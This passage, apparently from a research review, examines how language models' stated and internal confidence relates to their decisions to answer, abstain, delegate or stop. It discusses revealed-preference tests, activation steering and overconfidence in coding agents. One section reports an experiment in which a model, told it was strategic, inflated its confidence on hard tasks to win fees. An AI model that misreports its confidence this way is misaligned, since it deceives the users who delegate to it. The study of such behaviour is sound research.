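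Even so, the tests can detect when a stated probability has no connection to the decision. They would also work for a system's confidence in itself, where the unknown is whether the system's own answer is right and the actions are answering and deferring. Suppose a system states 70% confidence on each of 100 questions and answers half of them. If it is right on 85% of those it answers and would be right on only 55% of those it declines, its decisions use information about itself that its stated confidence omits. The observer would need the system's answers to the questions it declined, which Ackerman obtained by also asking every question outside the game.

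### Are a model's preferences stable?

Both tests require the model's utility function to be the same for every patient. If that function penalizes false alarms heavily under one wording and lightly under another, the model has no single threshold from which to infer its confidence. Economists have a test for whether an agent's choices could come from one stable set of preferences.

Suppose an assistant has $10 to spend on apples and loaves of bread in each of two shops.

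| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | What it buys | Cost of what it buys in the other shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shop | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves ($10) | $8 |
| Second shop | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves ($10) | $8 |

In the first shop, the assistant could have bought 4 apples and 2 loaves and had $2 left, so it seems to prefer 2 apples and 4 loaves. In the second shop, it could have bought 2 apples and 4 loaves and had $2 left, so it seems to prefer the opposite. No utility function under which more is better can explain both purchases. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, rules out contradictions like this, including those that arise through a longer chain of choices. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that an agent's choices satisfy GARP if and only if some utility function under which more is better explains them.

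A common measure of how badly choices violate GARP is the fraction to which an observer would have to shrink the budgets before the contradictions disappear. It is 1 for a fully consistent agent and 0.8 here, because with budgets below $8 neither purchase would show that the assistant had turned down the other.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reviews tests of this kind on language models. In an early one, GPT-3.5 had an average consistency score above 0.997 in choices about risk, time, food and sharing money with others, which was higher than people scored in similar experiments. But each choice involved only two goods, and there were few budgets, so the model had few chances to contradict itself. In another study, giving models specialist roles such as "biotechnology expert" or "economist" made their choices substantially less consistent. Tests of a stricter set of axioms, which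 cover choices between gambles, found widespread violations, although models that reasoned for longer did better. Andrews recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions and checking consistency within that batch, because there is no reason to expect a model to have the same preferences in different roles.

Andrews also describes a test that needs no stated beliefs. The agent divides money among assets, each of which pays out in only one state of the world, at prices that vary from one question to the next. A theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito gives the exact condition under which a single belief and a single risk-averse utility function could explain all the choices. If one state were "the system completes the job", we could use the test on a system's belief about itself. But the test relies on Savage's assumption that money is worth the same to the agent in every state.

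Andrews mainly proposes that developers could measure violations of such conditions and penalize them in training, which they can do without knowing the correct answers. A model trained this way would be easier to interpret, because some belief and utility function would fit its choices. Andrews stresses that both could still be terrible. A consistent model that overrates itself on every task would incur no penalty.

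### Preferences recovered from investment choices

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured the risk preferences of twelve models by asking them to choose investments. Each option had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies, and the model had to reply with a single letter. In one example, option A returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and option B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. B adds 7 points of return and 300 units of variance, so if a model values an option at its expected return minus k times its variance, choosing A means its k is above 7/300, or about 0.023. Repeating this with many pairs narrows down k.

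With open models, Buchanan and Foster could read the preference directly. Before choosing a word, a language model gives every possible word a score, and the difference between the scores for "A" and "B" determines the odds of choosing one over the other. Economists assume the same relationship between utilities and choices in a standard model of people's decisions, but they have to infer the utilities. Buchanan and Foster also had to infer the preferences of closed models, which they did by asking each question many times.

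All twelve models were averse to risk, but the degree varied enough between developers to change which investments a user would end up with. The models almost never chose an option that was worse in both respects, and their rankings of options had almost no contradictions. However, moving an option in the list, or adding a third option that was clearly worse than one of the others, could change how strongly a model favored an option. The order of preference mostly stayed the same, so these changes could alter the choice itself mainly when the model was close to indifferent.

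That is a serious limitation for inferring confidence, because a system's decision threshold is the point at which it is indifferent. Suppose a model's log-odds of accepting a job are 4q − 3, as in the earlier example with a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, so that it is indifferent at a confidence of 0.75. If moving "accept" to the top of the list adds 0.4 to the log-odds, the model will be indifferent at 0.65. An observer who ignored the change would still take indifference to mean a confidence of 0.75, which is 10 percentage points too high.

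The evidence does not yet justify measuring a model's risk aversion on investments and using it to interpret the model's decisions about its own work. Buchanan and Foster required an immediate one-letter reply, whereas an agent deciding whether to accept a job may reason at length, and the results that Andrews reviews vary with the model, its role and the subject of the choice. A safer approach is to measure risk preferences in the same setting as the decisions of interest, varying the wording and the order of options in both. Another is to train a chosen risk preference into the model. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched them closely. A researcher could then study the confidence of a model whose attitude to risk is known, at least for choices similar to those in its training.

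### Reports that earn the agent work

A system may also have a reason to misstate its confidence. If it benefits whenever a user gives it a task, it gains by reporting high confidence whether or not it expects to succeed. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analyze this situation in *The Confidence Game* and then put a language model in it.

A user has two tasks, one after the other. She can do a task herself, which takes effort worth 0.50 and always succeeds, or pay an agent 0.10 to try it. A completed task is worth 1 to her, so she should delegate when the agent's chance of success is above 0.60. The agent knows whether its chance is 0.85 (an easy task) or 0.15 (a hard one) and reports one of the two. Some agents are honest and some are strategic. High-ability agents get easy tasks more often. The user does not know which kind of agent she has, and she must delegate a task to learn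 whether the agent would succeed at it. A strategic agent wants to earn as much in fees as possible, and the fee is the same whether it succeeds or fails.

Inflating a report earns the agent a fee now, but if it then fails, it may lose the user's trust and therefore the next fee. A low report avoids this risk because the agent does not get the task. Let δ be the weight the agent puts on the first fee and 1 − δ the weight on the second. Suppose its reputation is fragile, so that a single failure loses the user's trust. On a hard task, reporting the truth is worth 1 − δ, because the agent gets only the second fee. Bluffing is worth δ + 0.15(1 − δ), because the agent gets the first fee for certain and the second only if it succeeds, which has probability 0.15. Bluffing is therefore better when δ exceeds 0.85(1 − δ), which means δ above about 0.46.

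At lower values of δ, the agent still bluffs some of the time. If strategic agents never bluffed, a high report could only come from an easy task, and the user would attribute any failure to bad luck. Bluffing would then not hurt the agent's reputation, so the agent would start to bluff. This is why Arghal and colleagues find no equilibrium in which strategic agents always tell the truth. An agent whose reputation can survive one failure should bluff on every hard task, whatever δ is.

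Understating confidence on an easy task benefits an agent only in the unusual case where the user regards a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents report high confidence on all their easy tasks, so this can happen only if the user believes that fewer than half of agents are honest. In those equilibria, strategic agents report low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on some hard ones, and the usual meaning of the report is reversed.

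### How a language model played

In the prompt, Arghal and colleagues told the language model, GPT-oss-120b, that it was a strategic agent of high ability and gave it its true chance of success, so it could not misreport through ignorance. They varied δ and the user's beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability to create 100 situations, and ran each 20 times with an easy task and 20 times with a hard one. The model reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. The table compares its rate of bluffing on hard tasks with the equilibrium.

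| Weight on the first fee (δ) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust reputation, model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Robust reputation, equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fragile reputation, model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| Fragile reputation, equilibrium | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |

With a fragile reputation, the model bluffed at close to the predicted rate until δ passed 0.46, then bluffed more often, though less than predicted. It behaved much the same with a robust reputation, as if one failure could still make the user stop trusting it.

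The model also had to state the fee it expected from each report, in the current round and the next. When its totals for the two reports differed, it chose the report with the higher total 95% of the time. But its estimates were too pessimistic. They implied that the user would delegate after a high report 68% of the time, when in fact she always would, and that the model would earn less than half of the next fee even with a robust reputation. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model made coherent decisions based on wrong beliefs about the user.

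This conclusion depends heavily on the prompt. The model wrote its expected fees just before its report, in the same reply, which makes the two more likely to agree, as may also have happened in the contract experiment. In another version, the model only had to state how likely the user was to delegate after each report, and most of the payoff it missed came from not acting on its own estimates. The wording also changed what the model responded to. It responded to δ but hardly to the user's trust when it gave only its report, and the reverse when it also stated its estimates of what she would do. The model bluffed on a large share of hard tasks under every prompt that clearly described the user's aims. But all of these prompts told the model that it was strategic and that its report need not be true, so they do not show that it would bluff without those instructions.

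The same incentives affected its reports on real questions, where it had to estimate its own chances of being right. On multiple-choice mathematics problems outside the game, the model's average stated confidence was 82% and its accuracy 73%. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 19. Its reports also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Average confidence was 29 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones outside the game, but only 14 points higher inside it. Accuracy on answers given at least 90% confidence fell from 87% to 74%.

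A user who knows that an agent exaggerates can discount its reports, but she still cannot use them to tell apart tasks that the agent reports on in the same way. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and every agent reports as GPT-oss-120b did. A high report then means a chance of success of just under 60% instead of 85%, so she should do every task herself, including the easy ones that the agent would probably have completed. Arghal and colleagues estimate that, because of the model's reporting, a trusting user would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. If she knew exactly how the model reports, she would recover less than a third of that loss.

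A second decision might expose this kind of bluffing. Suppose the agent could also pay to have its work checked, and gained from doing so only on hard tasks. If it used its real estimate for that decision, it would buy checks mostly for the hard tasks it had reported as easy. Whether it bought a check would then predict failure among tasks with the same stated confidence, so the agent would fail the first of Yamin and colleagues' tests. They acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deceive without failing. To do so here, it would have to forgo checks it had reason to buy.

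## Whether an internal confidence signal drives the choice

A model may defer more often when its confidence is low even if its confidence has no effect on the decision. Suppose a question contains an obscure name and three dates. The model may have separately learned to give such questions low confidence and to defer on them. Confidence and deferral would then be correlated only because the visible difficulty of the question affects both. In the Delegate Game, the spread of a model's answers predicted what it delegated even after Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, but he could control only for signs he had measured. Changing the confidence signal inside the model avoids this problem because the question stays the same.

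*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Google DeepMind, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) describes a four-phase experiment with such an intervention. The researchers measured confidence when the models could not abstain, used it to predict abstention, altered the internal state of one model, and finally told the models how confident they had to be to answer.

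### Predicting abstention

The models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. In the first phase, each answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions, which the researchers had converted to four-option multiple choice. The main measure of confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. The raw probabilities were too high, so the researchers adjusted them to match the model's success rate on another 1,000 questions. They did this by dividing the model's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities.

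In the second phase, the same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o, which got 64% of the questions right in the first phase, now abstained on 57%. It abstained more often on questions where its earlier confidence was low. Near the middle of the range, confidence 10 points lower went with an abstention rate about 12 points higher. The researchers compared confidence with three other predictors: how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the options shuffled, how closely Wikipedia articles matched the question, and a numerical summary of the question's wording. The standardized effect of confidence was roughly ten times that of any other predictor.

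These controls make visible difficulty a less likely explanation but do not rule it out. A question can be harder or easier than it looks, and the summary of the wording kept only 23% of the variation in the representation it came from. The prompt also warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. A model could therefore have abstained because it rejected all four answers, rather than because it was unsure which was right.

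### Changing the signal

At each layer, a language model turns the text it has read into long lists of numbers called activations. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers to these activations, which can change what the model does next. The researchers needed access to the activations for the third phase, so they ran it only on Gemma.

To find a direction in Gemma's activations that might represent confidence, the researchers took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it could have abstained. It had strongly preferred its answer to abstaining on 25 of them, and only slightly on the other 25. The researchers subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. They then added the difference to Gemma's activations on 500 other questions to raise its confidence, or subtracted the difference to lower its confidence.

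Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. Abstention rose to 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. The questions were the same, so their visible difficulty cannot explain the change. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell only from 59% to 54% as it went from answering a third of them to answering nearly all, so it had not been very good at abstaining on the questions it would get wrong.

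The steering affected abstention, but it may have changed more than Gemma's confidence. The two groups of questions differed both in Gemma's average confidence in its best answer (0.64 versus 0.29) and in the probability it gave to abstaining (0.12 versus 0.27). The steering direction could therefore partly reflect a readiness to answer that is unrelated to the chance of being right.

The researchers tried to separate these possibilities statistically. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstention option to the answers, and 26% to a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence. The 67% figure is less informative than it seems, because a shift of probability from abstaining to answering is almost the same as the change in behavior it is supposed to explain. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining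 was more probable than any answer. A better check would be to steer Gemma when it cannot abstain and see whether its confidence in its answers changes.

### Strict thresholds and low confidence

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to estimate silently how likely its answer was to be correct, and to answer only if that estimate exceeded a threshold T. The researchers varied T from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The models abstained more as T rose, whereas the models in RiskEval had largely ignored rising penalties. But Gemma hardly responded to the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain on every question when T was 100%.

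They then fitted a formula to the choices. Leaving out a term for the difficulty of the question, it is

log-odds of abstaining = (T − shift − scale × C)/τ,

where C is the adjusted confidence from the first phase and τ measures how gradually the model switches from answering to abstaining. The model is equally likely to do either when T equals shift + scale × C. If it followed the instruction exactly and acted on C, the shift would be 0 and the scale 1.

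| Model | Abstention in phase 2 | Confidence at which it abstained half the time in phase 2 | Scale | Shift | Value of T at which it abstains half the time when C is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38% | 0.66 | 1.0 | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 74% | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% |

The 77% figure for GPT-4o is doubtful because the published coefficients for the fit to confidence alone give 2.746/4.871, or about 56%. The last column leaves out the difficulty term. If this formula uses the same difficulty scale as the second phase, including difficulty at its average value raises DeepSeek's figure from 76% to about 96%, which would mean that DeepSeek answers too readily rather than following the instruction almost exactly.

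GPT-4o seems very cautious. According to the fit, when its measured confidence is 80% and it is told to answer if it is more than 50% sure, it abstains more than half the time. The researchers suggest that such models treat errors as worse than unnecessary abstentions. But a model that followed the instruction exactly and believed it had a 46% chance of being right would behave the same way. The formula fits both explanations because shift + scale × C can describe either a distorted confidence or a distorted threshold.

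The prompt's wording is another possible explanation. It described abstaining as seeking the advice of an "oracle LLM" and stated no penalty for doing so. If the oracle is always right, abstaining is worth as much as a correct answer. Setting d equal to b in the threshold formula then gives a threshold of 100%, so a model optimizing only for a correct final answer would always consult the oracle. GPT-4o could therefore favor abstaining without underestimating its own accuracy or being averse to errors in general.

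Adjusting the probabilities makes overconfidence even harder to detect. DeepSeek's raw probabilities were so extreme that the researchers had to divide its scores by 29.3, compared with 4.1 for GPT-4o. For DeepSeek, an adjusted confidence of 74% corresponds to a raw probability indistinguishable from 100%. Its abstentions could therefore come from an extremely overconfident model with an extremely strict threshold, or from a calibrated model with a threshold of 74%. By adjusting confidence to match accuracy, the researchers in effect chose the second description and attributed any remaining bias to the threshold.

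They report that adjusted confidence predicted abstention better than raw confidence did, explaining 15% of the variation for GPT-4o instead of 6%. They conclude that adjusted confidence is closer to what the model uses. That may be right, but raw probabilities bunched near 100% would fit a smooth curve badly whatever the model used. The steering experiment does not show whether they are right either, because it did not establish what probability the signal represents.

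### Confidence or commitment

Kumaran, who also led the four-phase experiment, found that in models without extended reasoning, stated confidence can predict a model's commitment to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The same was true of four models that reason at length, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set. The median difference in AUROC was 0.16.

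Kumaran then used probes to look for the source of this pattern inside Gemma 4 31B. A probe is a simple statistical model that predicts something, such as whether an answer is correct, from a model's activations. Just after Gemma had answered, and before any mention of abstaining, one probe predicted whether it would later commit to the answer with an AUROC of 0.94. Another predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of only 0.66. Before Gemma answered, the probe for commitment reached only 0.68. Much of the signal therefore appeared after Gemma had answered.

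The two probes' directions were almost exactly at right angles, so a change along one barely affected the other. The commitment signal also fell into two separate clusters instead of varying smoothly. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the answers, and Gemma later withheld 15.3%. The signal looks more like a decision the model has nearly made than an estimate of its chances.

Kumaran also steered Gemma along a direction associated with stated confidence, after removing the part it shared with the direction for output probabilities. Gemma abstained more often when steered towards low confidence. Steering it towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because it seldom abstained anyway. Something specific to stated confidence can therefore influence the choice, but this does not mean that writing down a rating causes the later decision.

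If stated confidence and choice both reflect readiness to commit, their agreement is poor evidence that either reflects a belief about the chance of success. Suppose a model is ready to commit to 80 of its 100 answers. It gives those 80, reporting 90% confidence in each, and withholds the other 20, reporting 40% confidence in each. If half the answers in each group are right, its reports predict its choices perfectly but don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An observer who took the reports as beliefs would call the model overconfident by 40 points on the answers it gave and underconfident by 10 points on those it withheld. This could partly explain the close fit that Barkan and colleagues found between stated confidence and accepted contracts.

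But a mistaken belief could look much the same. A model that wrongly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will rate that answer highly and commit to it, so the error helps to predict the choice but not whether the answer is right. Kumaran's evidence that the rating is more than a noisy estimate of correctness does not rule out a stable mistaken belief that affects both the rating and the decision. The test suggested for the Delegate Game could help here too. If the model learns that half of a group of its answers were right, a belief about its accuracy should change, while a mere disposition to commit might not.

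### Words inserted into the reasoning

*Nudgeability* tests a simpler intervention that uses words instead of activations. Nine open models could each answer a problem or call a tool for help. When a model was about to finish reasoning, the researchers inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer", then let it continue reasoning and choose. Each pair of runs had the same problem and the same reasoning up to the inserted sentence.

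Nine models each did two tasks. In one, they answered yes-or-no questions that needed several steps of reasoning, and could use a tool to search for evidence. In the other, they answered questions about supplied passages, and could use a tool to find the relevant ones. In all 18 combinations of model and task, the models delegated more after the sentence of doubt, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. On the invented curve used earlier, where escalation falls by 1.5 points for each point of accuracy, a difference of that size would change implied confidence by about 14 points.

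The researchers also checked whether each change of decision matched the model's ability. A change was appropriate if the model switched to delegating a problem it had failed without the tool, or to answering one it had solved without it. The median share of appropriate changes was 42%, only 2 percentage points higher than if the same number of changes had fallen on problems at random. The table shows some of the variation, including one of two larger models tested separately.

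| Model and task | Difference in delegation between doubt and confidence (points) | Appropriate changes | Compared with random changes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, passages | 14.0 | 58% | +18.8 |
| Gemma4-31B, yes-or-no questions | 17.3 | 44% | +11.1 |
| Gemma4-E4B, passages | 66.5 | 29% | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, yes-or-no questions | 70.0 | 48% | −1.1 |

The inserted sentence was the same for every problem, so it gave the model no information about which ones it could solve. A model could respond selectively only by combining the sentence with some sense of its own ability, for example by ignoring the doubt when it had good reason to trust its answer. A model that always obeyed the sentence could do no better than one that changed its choices at random. The models had some sense of their ability. In 17 of the 18 experiments, when no sentence was inserted, they delegated a larger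 share of the problems they would fail than of those they would solve. But the median difference was only 5.6 points, and the changes caused by the sentences depended little on the models' sense of their ability.

The sentences may not have worked by changing confidence. "I do not feel confident" might prompt a model to call the tool regardless of how likely it estimates it is to be right. A sentence that expresses no particular confidence, "This is the answer I arrived at", usually had little effect, but it reduced delegation by 31 points for Qwen3-32B on the yes-or-no questions. It does suggest that the matter is settled, which would fit Kumaran's account of commitment. When the researchers replaced the tool with a free expert and told the models that it would return a correct answer, the models still answered between 19% and 96% of problems themselves. Habit may explain the higher figures,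 as with Ackerman's perfect teammate.

### Choosing an internal measure

A researcher has to decide which signal counts as the model's confidence before saying that an internal signal shows overconfidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared two candidates in 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, they asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 and recorded the probability it gave to its answer.

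The models' confidence ratings and probabilities had a correlation of 0.48 when the results were averaged for each combination of model, task and prompt. Within a combination, the correlation from one question to the next averaged only 0.135, and this is the comparison that matters for deciding which answers to withhold. It was low partly because ratings and probabilities often bunched near the top of the scale, leaving little variation to compare. Models trained to follow instructions had a larger expected calibration error in their ratings than the corresponding base models (0.287 against 0.191). Prompts that criticized or praised the model could raise its ratings without bringing them closer to its probabilities.

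Zhang and colleagues do not treat the output probability as the model's true uncertainty, since it is often miscalibrated too. It is an even poorer guide for models that reason at length, because their reasoning has usually settled on an answer before they write it. The probability of the final word then shows little about how uncertain the model was while reasoning.

A probe might recover more than either measure, but what it learns to detect depends on how researchers label its training examples. A probe trained on whether answers are right or wrong may find a signal that the model does not use when it decides, while one trained on the model's decisions may find readiness to commit rather than confidence.

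A readout trained on correct and incorrect answers may measure something other than correctness on unfamiliar questions. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. The resulting confidence followed accuracy on questions similar to those in training, but in other subjects it followed how strongly the model favored one answer over the others. Such a measure would miss errors the model makes consistently, because the model would favor the wrong answer just as strongly. Yax and colleagues trained the models themselves rather than separate probes, but a probe trained on one subject could fail in the same way on another.

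Outsiders cannot run most of these tests on closed models, because the companies do not give them access to the activations. The four-phase experiment used GPT-4o in every phase except steering, and both steering experiments used Gemma, Google's family of open models. Inserting sentences into a model's reasoning requires less access, but some companies summarize or encrypt the reasoning, or check it for edits. A company could steer its own closed model and publish the results, but outsiders could not repeat the experiment.

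## Continuing, asking, stopping and reporting completion in long tasks

An agent fixing a bug might open dozens of files, edit a few, run the tests and then submit its work. At any step it could have stopped, asked the user a question or passed the task to a stronger model, so one long task contains many choices. Anyone who runs the agent can record these choices, even if the model is closed. But the agent's chance of success and the effort needed to finish both change as it works, so the same choice can imply different levels of confidence at different steps.

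### When to hand over

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* derives a rule for when an agent should hand over a task partway through. A cheap agent has completed t of T steps, each of which costs k. At any point it can hand the task to a stronger agent for a single charge of g, and the stronger agent succeeds with probability q. A wrong final answer costs L. Let p be the cheap agent's current estimate of the probability that it will get the right answer if it finishes.

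Handing over now has an expected cost of g + (1 − q)L. Finishing alone has an expected cost of (T − t)k + (1 − p)L. The steps already taken appear in neither sum, because the agent cannot get their cost back. Handing over is cheaper when

p < q − g/L + (T − t)k/L.

Without the last term, this is the threshold for a single decision to escalate. The last term is the cost of the remaining steps divided by the cost of an error, so it shrinks as the agent nears the end of the task.

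Suppose a task has 100 steps, with penalties of 0.05 per step, 4 for handing over and 20 for an error, and the stronger agent is right 90% of the time.

| Steps completed | 0 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over if p is below | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

If an agent at step 40 puts its chance of success at 0.80, finishing has an expected loss of 7, with 3 from the remaining steps and 4 from errors. Handing over has a loss of 4 + 2 = 6, so the agent should hand over. At step 80, an agent with the same belief should finish, because the remaining steps add only 1 and the total is 5.

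An observer can use the rule in reverse. An agent that carries on at step 40 has an implied confidence of at least 0.85. One that carries on until step 60 and then hands over has an implied confidence of about 0.80 at that point, unless something like a failed test suddenly changed its belief. A long task can therefore give a fairly exact estimate of confidence, whereas a single choice would give only a bound.

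These figures assume that the agent weighs costs as the formula does. The developer pays for each step, but if the agent gives that expense no weight, its threshold is 0.70 throughout. If training has also made the agent so reluctant to hand over that it treats doing so as a cost of 12, its threshold drops to 0.30. A calibrated agent with a 50% chance of success would then continue at step 40, and an observer using the developer's costs would call it overconfident by at least 35 percentage points.

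The rule also assumes that the stronger agent's chance of success, q, doesn't depend on how the work has gone so far. If the cheap agent is struggling because the bug would be hard for anyone, q might be 0.60 instead of 0.90, and the threshold at step 40 would be 0.55.

Even an agent that shares all the losses may be right to continue below the threshold, because the formula compares handing over now only with working alone to the end. Suppose the agent at step 40 is about to run a test that has a 0.8 probability of passing. A pass would raise its belief from 0.80 to 0.95, and a failure would lower it to 0.20. If the agent plans to finish alone after a pass and hand over after a failure, its expected loss is about 4.4, compared with 6 for handing over at once. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* proves, for a simplified model of the evidence, that the best policy still has a threshold at each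 step. That threshold is never higher than the formula's, because keeping the option to hand over later cannot increase the expected loss. An observer who uses the simple formula may therefore overestimate the confidence of an agent that is only waiting for a test result.

The paper tests a version with one fixed threshold on a small coding model that could hand its task over to a larger one. The estimate of p came from a formula fitted to earlier runs with known outcomes, rather than from the model's own reports. At equal cost, handing over midway worked better than waiting for a finished answer before deciding whether to hand over. The estimates also separated successes from failures better as the small model wrote more. A model's unfinished output can therefore contain evidence of failure, but this does not mean that the model itself uses that evidence.

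### Confidence before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that usually require changes to several files. A second agent built on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished patch (the proposed code change). The second agent could read the code but not run the tests.

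| Model | Actual success rate | Estimate at 25% of steps | At 50% | At 75% | After the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Gemini's average estimate before work began was 99%. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%. The estimates also separated successes from failures poorly. The AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58 for estimates made after the patch and slightly higher for those made before work began, although with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

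Errors of this size in an agent's confidence would lead to large losses under the stopping rule. In the example above, an agent should submit its finished work only if its confidence is at least 70%. An agent that estimated a 73% chance of success on every task would always submit. If it succeeded on 35% of tasks, its expected loss from errors would be 13 per task, compared with 6 for handing over.

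The falling estimates in the middle of the table do not fit the pattern expected from learning. An agent with sound beliefs should not be able to predict which way its confidence will move, because if it expected to be less sure later, it should be less sure now. An agent that starts out overconfident will tend to lower its estimate as evidence comes in, but it should lower it more on the tasks it is going to fail. Instead, GPT's and Gemini's estimates fell by similar amounts whatever the outcome, and Claude's fell slightly more on tasks it went on to solve. At the last checkpoint, Claude's average estimate was 10 points below its actual success rate, so a user who had stopped work based on these estimates would have abandoned many tasks that Claude was going to complete.

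Claude's average then jumped from 17% to 61% when it saw the finished patch. This may be partly because the prompt used during the work told the second agent to look for signs of confusion. Kaddour and colleagues also suspect that a plausible patch is reassuring. On one task involving a browser's dark mode, the second agent first gave a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on a setting whose exact name it could not look up. It raised this to 82% after seeing a neat patch, but the patch failed.

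Telling the second agent to search for bugs lowered its estimates. With GPT, the estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad patches, so subtracting a fixed amount would have worked equally well. With Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more for bad patches, though again this difference could be due to chance.

Barkan and colleagues had ten models attempt 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of programming problems. The models could make up to 70 tool calls per task, such as opening a file or running a command. After each call, the model itself reported how likely it was to succeed in the end. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less so. Models that reasoned at length were no better than the rest at estimating their chances.

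The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve, so at first they got better at predicting which tasks they would solve and which they would fail. Their confidence on the tasks they would fail then slowly rose too, and by the later steps their predictions distinguished the two groups less well than at the start. Several Sonnet models improved again when asked to reflect on the work they had submitted. These models were already overconfident at the start, so the evidence should on average have lowered their estimates. This makes a rise in average confidence harder to explain as learning than a fall would be.

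The two studies differ on which way Claude's confidence moves, but they questioned different agents. An outsider reading an unfinished attempt mainly sees what is missing, while the agent doing the work may treat each completed step as progress. The models, tasks and prompts also differed.

### What the decision to stop would add

Both studies measured stated confidence, and neither let the working agent hand the task over. If an agent reported 60% confidence at step 40 of the earlier example and still continued, either it would not be acting on its report or it would be weighing the possible outcomes differently from the developer.

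A researcher could separate these possibilities by saving a task halfway through and resuming many copies of it. Some copies would show how often the agent succeeds from there, which is its capability at that stage. In others, the researcher could let the agent hand the task over at various prices, with and without telling it the success rate for similar unfinished tasks. This comparison would have the same weaknesses as it does for a single escalation, but it would show whether the falling estimates in the table ever lead an agent to stop, or whether the rising ones keep it working.

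Stopping early is also ambiguous evidence of confidence. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment that gave agents six days and $3,000 to investigate the central question of an unpublished research paper. Both agents stopped after using less than half the money, and one declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. The early stops are weak evidence that the agents overrated their work, because their own reviews of their drafts had never recommended acceptance. They may have expected more work to make little difference, or had a habit of wrapping up. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools they consulted and cited its verdict in their final reports, which is better evidence of overconfidence.

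### Asking what the user wants

An agent can be confident that it can do a task and still be unsure what the task is. A user might ask it to "find me a shirt" without giving a size or color. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore has the agent report two numbers at each step. One is its confidence that its next action moves the task forward, given its current understanding of the request. The other is its estimate of how likely the request is to lack essential details. When the second number reaches a set level, the software asks the user for clarification.

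An agent's confidence that it understands a request should be distinguished from its confidence that it can do the work, because an agent that misreads the request will fail however well it does the work. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of having understood a request and would succeed 90% of the time if it had. Its overall chance of success is 45%. If an error loses the user 20 points and a question that would settle the meaning loses 1, the agent should ask, because asking raises its chance of success to 90% and avoids an average loss of 0.45 × 20 = 9 points. An agent that is 98% sure of its reading would avoid an average loss of only 0.36 points and should not ask. If the first agent doesn't ask, it may have overrated its understanding of the request while judging its skill correctly.

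Matsnev tested this method on five models in simulated shopping and household tasks, and left essential details out of half the requests. The main measure was F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were needed with the share of incomplete requests where it asked a question. On the household tasks, F1 was on average 73% higher than with a prompt that asked for a single confidence figure, and 36% higher than with a method that also kept earlier confidence reports in view. The new method had the highest F1 for all five models on the shopping tasks and for four of the five on the household tasks.

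F1 is a poor measure of whether an agent asks too readily. When half the requests are incomplete, an agent that asks every time scores 0.67, and so does one that asks about 60% of the incomplete requests and 20% of the complete ones, although the second agent bothers users far less. The software also asks whenever the reported number reaches a level chosen by the researcher, so the agent's own threshold cannot be inferred from how often the software asks.

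### Claims that the work is finished

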